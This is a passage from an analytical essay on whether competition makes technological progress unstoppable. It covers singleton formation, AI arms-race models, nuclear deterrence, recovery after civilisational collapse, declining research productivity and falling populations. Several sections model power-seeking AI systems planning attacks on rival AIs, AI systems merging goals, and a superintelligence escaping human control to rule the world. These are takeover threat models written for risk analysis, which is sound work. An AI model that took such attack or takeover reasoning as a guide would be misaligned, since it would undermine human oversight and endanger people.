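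Returns to intelligence may diminish as well. Under the scaling laws for language models, each equal reduction in error requires multiplying the computing power again. If AI self-improvement follows a similar pattern, the leader's progress will slow and its followers will close the gap. Slower progress would give the followers more time to prepare, but it would not save them if the leader were already powerful enough to disable them.

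The weaker powers can also combine. A leader with 30% of the world's military strength might defeat any other country alone and still lose to several together, as Napoleon did. The leader becomes safe from such a coalition once it has more than half of the total, which is roughly the point at which Davidson's trading bloc can outgrow the world. But its rivals must recognise the danger in time. In the growth example, the larger economy's share of combined output rises from 55% to 63% over the first six years, then to 86% over the next two.

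Better protection against AI takeovers would also tend to keep the world multipolar. A laboratory that secured its computers against a hostile AI would be harder for anyone to sabotage, including a well-meaning leader trying to stop a reckless competitor. Some safety measures may therefore make even a safe singleton harder to establish.

### Attacking before rivals can defend themselves

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss what they call the polarity problem, which is how likely it is that one superintelligence, rather than several, ends up in control. They consider AI systems that seek power and can plan. Suppose the first such system needs time *A* to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival appears after a lag *L* and needs time *D* to prepare a defence. The attack succeeds if *A* is less than *L* + *D*.

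If the rival lags by an average of 15 days, an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 3, the rival is usually ready 12 days before the attack finishes. With a few days' uncertainty in each figure, the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes only 6, a single winner is almost certain. The attacker also wins whenever defence takes longer than attack, even with no lag.

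A system that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It should attack if its chance of success is above 20%. If failure is worth 0, because the rival would stop trading with it or retaliate, that threshold rises to 60%. If failure is worth −1,000, perhaps because it would provoke a devastating counterattack, the threshold is about 96%.

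Additional rivals make victory harder, because the attacker must defeat all of them. If it had a 90% chance against each, independently of the others, it would have a 59% chance of defeating all five of five rivals and a 35% chance of defeating all ten of ten. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a system unsure whether it was ahead would have more reason to defend itself than to attack. But a method that worked against one rival might work against all, so the chances would not be independent. The model also treats a defence as permanent once it is ready, although real defences go out of date.

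In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) doubt that intelligence will ever be concentrated in a single mind. They argue that past leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They cite their own finding that AI models trained to reason simulate debates between different points of view, and that encouraging these debates makes the models more accurate. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", with billions of people and perhaps trillions of AI agents working together and checking one another.

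This argument is better evidence that advanced AI will consist of many minds than that power will stay divided. A singleton can contain any number of minds. Even if the best AI is a large society of agents, one company or government could own all the computers that run it. Evans and colleagues seem aware of this, since they also argue that institutions should deliberately divide power, which would be unnecessary if intelligence could not be concentrated.

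### Merging by agreement

Rivals could also form a singleton by agreement. *Paths to singleton* suggests that AI systems might settle a conflict by combining their goals. Suppose one system controls 70% of the resources and another controls 30%, and each system's chance of winning a war equals its share. Suppose also that a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. On average, fighting would leave the stronger system with 56% of the original resources and the weaker one with 24%. Both would do better under any merger that devoted more than 56% of the resources to the stronger system's goals and more than 24% to the weaker one's.

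Human governments face the same incentives, but a president cannot prove what a successor will do. AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code, or jointly build a successor that each could check. If so, they could make agreements that human rivals would not trust each other to keep. Each system would still need to know that the inspected code was the code actually running, and that the other side had not hidden a second system.

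*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes two outcomes for nuclear powers. In one, the governments put all advanced AI development into a single data centre and build a superintelligence that tries to please all of them. In the other, they compete at similar strength until they sign a treaty enforced by AI systems that each side has verified. The author calls both outcomes multipolar because no country dominates. But either would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition if the shared AI controlled the main features of the world order and could defeat any member that rebelled.

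The author gives a 25% chance to a multipolar outcome of this general kind, 17% to domination by one country, and 58% to an existential catastrophe, usually an AI takeover. These are personal guesses, and they depend heavily on definitions, because a single AI that took over the world would also be a singleton.

### What would decide the outcome

Much of the disagreement comes down to a few questions that people can partly answer by observation.

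| Question | Evidence for a single winner | Evidence for lasting rivals |
|---|---|---|
| How fast can AI improve itself? | Progress keeps accelerating without more computing power | Each gain is harder than the last, or must wait for new chips |
| How quickly do ideas spread? | The leader's lead grows, even though rivals can study its products | Followers match each new model within months |
| Is attack easier than defence? | AI regularly breaks into well-protected rival laboratories | Defenders find and repair weaknesses first |
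| Does nuclear deterrence survive? | One country can find every hostile submarine and stop nearly every missile | Enough weapons stay hidden or get through |

The evidence on the first question changed considerably in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and observed no bottleneck that would stop it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounded, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is more sceptical, noting that Anthropic commissioned METR's report shortly before selling shares to the public and redacted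 what METR considered its most useful evidence.

OpenAI has published separate evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting text had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. But this weakens the case for a single winner, because if two companies accelerate at about the same time, neither necessarily pulls away.

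Acceleration can also fade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) models AI progress as a set of feedback loops. In a simple loop, better AI provides more research labour, which increases research effort, which produces better AI. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI adds 2% to research labour, each 1% increase in labour adds 0.6% to research effort, and each 1% increase in effort improves AI by 0.7%. The first improvement then leads to a further improvement of 2 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.84%, so each round is smaller than the last. If each 1% increase in labour added 0.9% to research effort instead, the further improvement would be 1.26%, and progress would accelerate by itself.

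Wu's rough calculation with real data suggests that the loops are not yet self-sustaining but are getting stronger. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) judges that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research. He still thinks a shortage could slow research later, and he considers an intelligence explosion far from inevitable.

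### How quickly followers catch up

A lead based on secret methods lasts only as long as the methods stay secret. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in about 15 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times for developers catching up, which would shorten the wait to between 7 and 10 months. The higher estimates rely heavily on a few models that used unusually large amounts of computing power for their level of ability.

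By then the leader would have a better model. The follower would also need to discover or copy the methods behind the improvement. At present it can hire the leader's staff, read published papers and train on the answers that the leader's models give to customers. If AI systems took over the research, fewer people would know the important secrets, and a company could keep its best models for its own use. Rivals could therefore catch up more slowly during an intelligence explosion than they have in the past.

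A rival that eventually catches up with the leader may still be too late to protect itself. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a rival that appears three months after the leader is safe if an attack takes a year to prepare, but not if it takes a week. Their evidence on whether attack or defence is easier comes from computer security. An attacker with limited resources needs to find only one weakness the defender has missed, but a defender with much greater resources may be able to find and repair nearly every weakness, so cheap AI labour could eventually favour defence.

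### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A country leading in AI would not have a decisive strategic advantage if its rivals could still destroy its cities. Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack (Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours). Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if AI leaves this ability intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. It might win wars in other countries and gain a great deal of influence, but it could not safely invade a nuclear power.

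The leader would have to find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons in silos, on mobile launchers and on submarines at almost the same time. Goldstein and Salib note that much of the technology is old and not connected to any network, and that seawater limits how well sensors can detect a submarine. According to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, even a first strike that destroyed 95% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal would leave enough to do unacceptable damage. Out of 600 warheads, for example, 30 would survive. The leader also could not rehearse a cyberattack on its rival's nuclear systems without risking the war it wanted to avoid.

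*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could nevertheless overcome these obstacles by the mid-2030s, because most of them are financial. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, each additional missile would cost ten times as much as the interceptor that stops it. The leader could also afford large networks of satellites and underwater drones to track submarines.

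Most of this argument concerns design and paperwork, which AI can automate. The leader would still have to build and launch tens of thousands of interceptors, and its rivals would probably notice. They could respond by adding missiles, hiding their weapons better or setting them to launch automatically. A country that reached superintelligence a few months early would therefore need either a much faster way to disarm its rivals or enough time to build the interceptors without interference.

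Deterrence is also a poor defence against a rival that grows without attacking anyone. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war because another country had built more robots than expected. A country with 99% of the world's output would not be a singleton while others could destroy it, but it would have the resources to work on removing that threat for decades. Nuclear weapons may therefore only delay a singleton.

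Rivals might not wait that long. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that governments might risk nuclear war to prevent another country from acquiring AI that could threaten their survival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. For this to work, states would have to detect the attempt early and stop it without starting a larger war.

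If such sabotage worked, it would keep the world multipolar by holding back its most powerful technology. Whenever a state tried to build superintelligence, the others would wreck the project. Competition would then stop the technology from advancing, at least for as long as every state could keep watching and sabotaging the others.

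## Catastrophe as an end to technological development

If states kept sabotaging one another's AI projects, they would hold back AI while other technologies advanced. Some people claim that only a catastrophe far more destructive than such sabotage could stop technological development altogether. But many disasters would only delay it, and the rivalry that drives technology forward may also make disasters more likely.

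### Two doors and a longer list

In the 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris described two possible futures. In the first, people stop improving intelligent machines. Harris argued that for this to happen, "something would have to destroy civilization as we know it", such as a nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact, and the damage would have to last for generation after generation. In the second, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than they are. Harris argued that the speed doesn't matter, because any rate of progress will eventually reach that point.

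Harris expects people to keep developing AI mainly because intelligence is so valuable, for curing Alzheimer's disease or understanding the economy, that they will build more of it if they can. This argument doesn't depend on rivalry and would apply just as well under a world government. He brings up competition later, calculating that a machine running a million times as fast as a brain would turn a six-month lead into one of 500,000 years. He fears that even a rumour of such a machine could make humanity "go berserk".

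Harris also says there is "no brake to pull", yet he wants something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an AI arms race. If states could agree not to race, they might also be able to agree to slow down or stop, but he does not consider that possibility.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *The Singularity* (2010) that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless a "defeater" intervenes, meaning anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to create more intelligent systems. His examples are "disasters, disinclination, and active prevention". He cannot rule out that a global war or a nanotechnology accident will stop technological progress entirely, and adds that energy or money might run short. But he thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational. People might not want such machines, or governments might block them with laws, money or force.

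Chalmers doubts that governments could keep blocking AI indefinitely. When he discussed the question with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not even try, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first. Their reasoning doesn't cover what would happen if people in every leading country lost interest in AI or became afraid of it.

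Most of Chalmers's motivational defeaters would stop only superintelligence, so they don't count against the catastrophe claim about technology in general. His list does count against Harris's two doors, because Harris was talking about intelligent machines and considered only destruction as a way of stopping them.

### How bad the disaster would have to be

Technological development has continued despite some terrible disasters. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people around 1350, yet Gutenberg was printing books there a century later. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population and sped up work on radar, rockets, jet engines and nuclear power.

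According to Bostrom, world output per person rose by about 860% during the twentieth century, an average of 2.3% a year. At that rate, a sudden loss of 20% would undo about ten years of growth, and a loss of 90% would undo about a century. Twenty per cent is the upper end of the estimate he cites for the harm from unchecked climate change. The calculation assumes that growth resumes at its old rate, but it might not if the disaster also destroyed universities, factories and trade.

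Bostrom points out that every collapse in history has been local, and that other advanced societies survived. Greeks, for instance, stopped writing after the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BCE and began again about four centuries later with letters borrowed from the Phoenicians. If civilisation collapsed everywhere at once, survivors would have no other advanced society to learn from, although they would still have libraries and ruins.

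A global collapse would also fall far short of extinction. Bostrom thinks humanity would probably survive an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States. It could also survive a plague that killed everyone it infected, even if 95% of people died, as long as some groups quarantined themselves in time. He considers such a disaster a massacre, but only a small setback for humanity as a whole.

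According to Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris's *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021), disasters tend to spare some regions, and as few as 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population. If the population grew by 1% a year, it would go from 300 to eight billion in about 1,700 years. At about 0.09% a year, the average growth rate between the year 1 and 1835, it would take nearly 20,000 years.

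The length of a collapse is weak evidence of whether it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a civilisation could remain much weaker for centuries and still be able to recover. It also notes that two disasters with similar losses could have very different results if one spared the knowledge and organisation that people needed to rebuild and the other did not. Someone living 500 years after a collapse might be unable to tell whether technological development had paused or ended.

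### Whether survivors could fail to rebuild

For a collapse to end technological development without killing everybody, people would have to survive indefinitely without ever rebuilding. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible disaster with this effect. The survivors would have thousands of years to rebuild, and only one group would need to succeed.

Humanity might instead rebuild and collapse repeatedly. Bostrom argues that an endless cycle would need a very unusual cause. It would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, including unusually careful or lucky ones, without any of them ever being able to learn to prevent it, and yet never be strong enough to wipe out humanity. He compares this to a finely adjusted mechanism that keeps technology within a narrow range.

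Suppose each time civilisation rebuilds, it has a 10% chance of becoming stable and a 5% chance of destroying humanity, and otherwise it collapses again. The chance of the cycle continuing after twenty rounds is 0.85 to the power 20, or about 4%. In the long run, there is a two-in-three chance of stability and a one-in-three chance of extinction. A cycle can therefore delay the outcome for a very long time, but it goes on forever only if both chances stay at zero or keep shrinking towards it.

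The main reason to doubt Bostrom's optimism is that a second industrial revolution would have less easily reached fuel than the first. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have since burned much of the fuel that was easiest to reach. Survivors could salvage refined metal from ruined cities and burn charcoal, as some Brazilian ironworks still do, but growing wood for charcoal takes land that they might need for food.

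Knowledge might be harder to recover than metal. A chemistry textbook is little use to people who cannot read it or have no pure chemicals. Many industrial skills pass from worker to worker without being written down, and would disappear within a generation if nobody practised them.

Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, considers these problems along with the loss of institutions and useful cultural habits. Survivors would have one advantage over their ancestors because they would know industry was possible. Rodriguez concludes that people could industrialise again, though perhaps much more slowly than the first time, but has since labelled the work outdated.

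People in several regions took up farming independently, so survivors of a global collapse would very probably farm again. Industrialisation began only once, so a second one is much less certain. The essays in a recent collection on past collapses, including Haydn Belfield's "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", look for patterns that might still apply. According to P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse*, many of the mechanisms of collapse have stayed the same throughout history. That helps explain how a collapse might begin, but no past society had to recover from a global one.

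People can also improve their chances of recovery in advance. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes recovery by how much survives a collapse and how long rebuilding is delayed. If half of civilisation's capacity survives, growth resumes after 50 years, and capacity then grows by 1% a year, it returns to its old level after about 120 years. If only 1% survives and growth takes 500 years to resume, the return takes about 960 years at the same growth rate. Stores of essential knowledge could raise the share that survives, and seed banks could help survivors to farm. The seed vault in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic, already holds over a million samples.

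A local collapse hardly affects the world's technology in the long run. A global collapse that left records and skilled people would probably delay it by decades or centuries. If the survivors were few and had lost most of their ancestors' knowledge, the delay could last thousands of years, and it would become permanent if an asteroid or a new disease killed them before they recovered. Only extinction would end human technology with certainty, so Harris's standard for ending technological development, the destruction of civilisation as we know it, is too low.

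### How racing affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI, in which a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

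A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and all choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, *x*, raises its chance of winning by *x*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is *xse*/*µ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its own AI is now more dangerous, an expected loss of *x*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. When *µ* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with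 two teams and 80% with five.

The results change if teams know more. The table uses the paper's formulas with *e* set to 0.5. Cutting safety can make up for any difference in capability when *µ* is 1, but capability matters much more when *µ* is 6.

| What each team knows | *µ* | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
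| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 6 | 8.1% | 18.7% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters a lot, a race with five teams is safer than a race with two. Only weak teams take big risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

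Knowledge about rivals is also dangerous in this model, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has an extra reason to cut back on safety. This complicates the 2026 plans to let outside evaluators into AI companies. If rivals fail to agree on a slowdown, what they have learned about each other may make them race harder. Evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing their findings about safety but not those about capability.

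Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could merge, or build enough trust to reduce their enmity. In their model, a developer with no rivals would choose complete safety because it would gain nothing by cutting safety. Real developers may not know how to make AI completely safe, and one with no rivals could still be overconfident. The model also assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so although it shows how competition can make an AI disaster more likely, it cannot show whether the teams would agree not to build the AI.

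### Three dangers of an AI race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country racing towards superintelligence could lose to a rival, start a war, or help create an AI that nobody controls. Losing to a rival would be terrible for that country, but the winner could keep developing technology. War is the most likely of the three to destroy the laboratories and factories that technology depends on.

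A race to develop advanced AI could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a government that feared a sudden attack might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear missiles. Governments can count each other's missiles but cannot easily measure each other's AI, so both sides might expect to win. A state might also attack because it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where there is already a risk of war between the United States and China.

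There are also reasons to doubt that a country would attack a rival to stop its AI development. Many leaders may still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power is dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be much more likely if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Taking superintelligence seriously may thus make governments more willing to fight over it, as well as more careful about building it.

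Loss of control is the danger that earlier arms races did not have. Racing takes time and staff away from safety research and makes rivals less willing to share what they learn. A 2020 survey the paper cites found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

The authors doubt, however, that the United States and China are fully committed to a race. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and note that American technology companies have often promoted the idea that it is. If they are right, a multipolar world could be less dangerous than an all-out race, and governments could avoid some of the danger by not starting one. They also think the two countries might cooperate on safety research even if other agreements failed.

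### Dangerous inventions and the risk per year

A disaster might also come from a technology that nobody was racing to build. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic" condition. He thinks it is mainly luck that people have not already invented a technology that destroys civilisation by default.

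Rivalry between states causes only part of this danger. The rest comes from what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. A world government with poor policing would still be in danger from them. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that harsh rule can create such people. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If the effect is real, a world dictatorship that watched everyone to prevent disaster would also give more people a reason to cause one.

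Ćirković also objects that Bostrom treats invention as a matter of chance. Researchers could map which technologies lead to which others, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. But a state looking for new weapons could use the same map, so making one would be much safer if rivals trusted each other. David Manheim's *Systemic Existential Risk* raises the possibility that catastrophe does not require a single dangerous invention. A civilisation may inevitably become fragile as it grows more complex, until several ordinary failures together can bring it down.

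Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of a disaster that ends technological development is 0.1% each year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.999 to the power 100, or about 0.905. If racing raises the yearly risk to 1%, that chance falls to about 0.366. Competition would then give technological development a 63% chance of ending within a hundred years, contrary to the claim that competition makes technology unstoppable.

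However, racing might also shorten the dangerous period. If a cautious world needed 1,000 years to reach technological maturity, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, its chance of getting there would be 36.8%. A racing world that took 100 years at 1% a year would have almost the same chance. By this arithmetic, racing is worse only if it multiplies the yearly risk by more than it multiplies the speed. If racing only doubled the speed, the world would face 500 years at 1% a year and have less than a 1% chance of reaching maturity.

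The effect of speed on the total risk therefore depends on where the danger comes from. If every new technology carries the same risk whenever people invent it, speed makes no difference. Asteroids strike at the same rate however fast technology advances, so faster progress leaves less time for one to hit before people reach a given level of technology. Safety research and treaties take years to complete, and slower progress gives people more time to finish them before dangerous technologies arrive.

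The yearly risk may also grow as more people gain access to dangerous technology. A ban is harder to keep with more actors and more years, and *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) applies the same arithmetic to disasters. If each of 100 groups has a 0.001% chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one over a century is about 10%.

If the number of groups instead doubles every two years, the chance is 7% after ten years, 46% after sixteen and 92% after twenty. Making each group ten times safer would delay this rise by only six or seven years. Shovelain and Turchin conclude that most of the danger could fall within a single decade. Their paper is an unfinished draft in which they still question some of their equations. The number of groups also could not keep doubling forever, and governments would probably restrict access after the first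 serious accident.

### A smaller disaster that stops a larger one

Shovelain and Turchin point out that small disasters are likely to happen before large ones. A disaster that fell far short of killing everyone might still wreck the industries that were about to produce something worse. Technology would then stop advancing before anybody could use it to destroy humanity. They cite an estimate that disasters short of extinction are two to three times as likely as those that cause it.

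An engineered disease, for instance, might kill a tenth of the world's people and close most biology laboratories for a generation. This would pause technological development, or end it if the survivors never recovered. If they did recover, they would face the same dangers again, knowing more about what could go wrong but perhaps with the same rivalries. Shovelain and Turchin also warn that if the number of dangerous groups grew fast enough, many small disasters could happen at once and add up to a large one.

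### Fear as a reason to unite

A disaster could also end competition without ending technological development. Bostrom suggests that a war with weapons of mass destruction might speed up the creation of a singleton by showing people what can happen when states fail to cooperate. His precedents are the League of Nations and the United Nations, founded after the First and Second World Wars.

Neither the League of Nations nor the United Nations came close to ruling the world. The United States never joined the League, and Japan and Germany announced in 1933 that they were leaving. At the United Nations, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto any action against itself. Even after a world war and the atomic bomb, the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree in 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. The Second World War left these two powers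 much stronger than the rest, and they competed in bombs, rockets and computers for over forty years.

A worse war might frighten people more, but it could also destroy the governments and communications that a union of states would need. Survivors might blame their enemies and rearm. The world wars are therefore fairly good evidence that disasters lead people to create new institutions, but they do little to show that states will give up their independence to those institutions.

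If a catastrophe frightened states into uniting and their common government banned further research, people could argue about whether the catastrophe had ended technological development. The government's decision would be the direct cause of the halt, and another world government might make the same decision without any disaster. The example would therefore not support the claim that only a catastrophe can end technological development.

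### When machines take over

Technology might keep advancing after an AI takeover, even if the takeover were the worst disaster in human history. Rendall and colleagues observe that a superintelligence that escaped human control could itself come to rule the world. Humans would have lost the competition, and perhaps their lives, but the superintelligence would have laboratories and factories, and reasons to improve them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that civilisation might recover from a collapse while the surviving humans remained permanently powerless.

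An AI race adds the danger of losing control of AI to the older danger of war. Technology is most likely to survive a loss of control, since even human extinction would end it only if no machines could continue it. This weakens the link between racing and the end of technology.

Machines might still stop developing technology. Chalmers suggests that an AI more intelligent than people could be unwilling to create a successor, perhaps because it saw that doing so was against its interests, and might prevent others from creating one, though it could still improve other technology, such as its power stations and spacecraft. And if an AI killed everyone before it had enough robots to mine fuel, repair power lines and make new chips, it would run only until its equipment broke down.

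## Slower ends: harder ideas, falling populations and physical limits

Technology could also stop advancing without a disaster or a decision to stop it, if ideas become too hard to find, too few people remain to look for them, or nothing important is left to invent. Rivals could compete as hard as ever in each case, so any of them would refute the catastrophe claim.

### Why growth takes more and more research

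For nearly half a century, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity in the chip industry by dividing the growth rate of chip density by the number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing companies' research spending by the average pay of highly skilled workers. Chip density kept growing by about 35% a year while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Other definitions of chip research spending gave factors between 8 and 26.

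For the whole American economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity by taking the growth in output that extra workers and machines cannot explain and dividing it by research effort. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century while growth slowed, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. To keep growing at the same rate, the country would have had to double its research effort about every 13 years. Research productivity also mostly fell for crops, cancer and heart disease, though one of two estimates for cotton showed an improvement.

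"Harder" here refers to sustaining percentage growth, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts as the same achievement as going from a billion to two billion. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark, and Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Researchers may be making as many inventions as ever, but with each adding a smaller percentage to what people can already do.

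Competition may explain part of the decline. The paper mentions that established companies may now spend more of their research budgets on defending their markets. If so, stronger competition could lead to more research without faster progress.

### What happens when researchers stop multiplying

Economists describe these effects with an equation for *g*, the yearly growth rate of technology:

*g* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

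*A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make technology grow twice as fast, and if it is less than 1, they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3 and λ is 1, then once technology is twice as good, improving it at the same rate takes eight times as many researchers.

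Growth can stay constant only if *L*^λ × *A*^(−β) stays constant. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the first factor grows at λ*n* and the second shrinks at β*g*. These rates balance when *g* = λ*n*/β, which is the long-run growth rate. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and 4% more researchers each year, technology grows by 1.25% a year. A one-time increase in researchers raises growth only temporarily, because long-run growth depends on how fast their number rises.

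The table shows the level of technology relative to today's if technology is now growing by 1% a year, λ = 1 and β = 3.

| Number of researchers | After 100 years | After 300 years | After 1,000 years | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 1.83 | 3.88 | 40 | None |
| Stays constant | 1.59 | 2.15 | 3.14 | None |
| Falls 1% a year | 1.43 | 1.57 | 1.59 | 1.59 |

If the number of researchers stays constant, progress keeps slowing but never stops. If the number keeps falling, technology approaches a ceiling, because total future research is finite. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, calls this the "Empty Planet" result. With a 1% annual decline and realistic values of λ and β, he finds that income per person would level off 60–90% above today's. Even if ideas never got harder to find, it would level off at about 2.7 times today's level.

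### Fewer children, fewer inventors

A population needs slightly more than two children per woman to replace itself. Jones cites United Nations figures from 2019 showing 1.8 births per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. The world has probably now fallen below replacement too. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whom Pethokoukis quotes, say that as far as anyone can tell this has never happened before, "not even during wars or pandemics".

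Robin Hanson expects the decline to bring innovation almost to a standstill. He assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, he argues that an economy that shrank to 40% of its peak, for example, would innovate at no more than 40% of its peak rate. A reader objected that innovation would slow but not stop while people were still around. Both can be right, since people could invent something every year without technology ever passing a certain level.

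Hanson estimates that level in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. Suppose the world economy doubles every *D* years until it peaks, then halves every *H* years forever. Its total output after the peak equals what it would have produced in another *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years of growth. Hanson takes *D* as 23.9 years and expects the peak in about thirty. If *H* is 60 years, the decline adds 43 years' worth of innovation at the pre-peak pace, for a total of 73. The total is 58 if *H* is 30, and 92 if *H* is 120.

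He calls this a pause because innovation could restart some time after fertility rose again, plausibly many centuries later. Fertility might recover without any change in policy. Jones notes that the population could shift toward groups with many children, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. But he finds that a society that waits too long to encourage births can end up on the Empty Planet even if it then follows the best possible policy. A small population might also lose knowledge. Tasmania's technology, for example, declined over thousands of years.

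Competition could delay this ending, but would not prevent it by itself. A frightened government can move more of its people into research, but only until everyone capable of research is doing it. If the population falls by 1% a year, doubling the share of people who do research makes up for about 69 years of decline. A permanent tenfold increase in that share would raise the ceiling in the table from 1.59 to 3.14 times today's level. Secrecy between rivals would make each extra researcher less useful.

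A government might also encourage larger families because it feared a more populous rival. If the policy worked, competition would help keep technology advancing. But a new researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and the policy would have to keep working for as long as people wanted progress to continue.

The population would fall slowly. At a decline of 1% a year, it would take about 900 years to go from eight billion people to one million. The decline might never look like a catastrophe, but its effects could last as long as those of one.

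### Machines as researchers

The equation does not require researchers to be human. If AI systems can do research, *L* can grow with the supply of computing power while the number of people falls.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the equation to estimate the effect. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In 2025, the authors estimated that the research effort AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, as developers trained better models and ran more copies of them. AI's contribution was still small, but once it rivalled that of human researchers, total research effort would grow at a rate closer to AI's.

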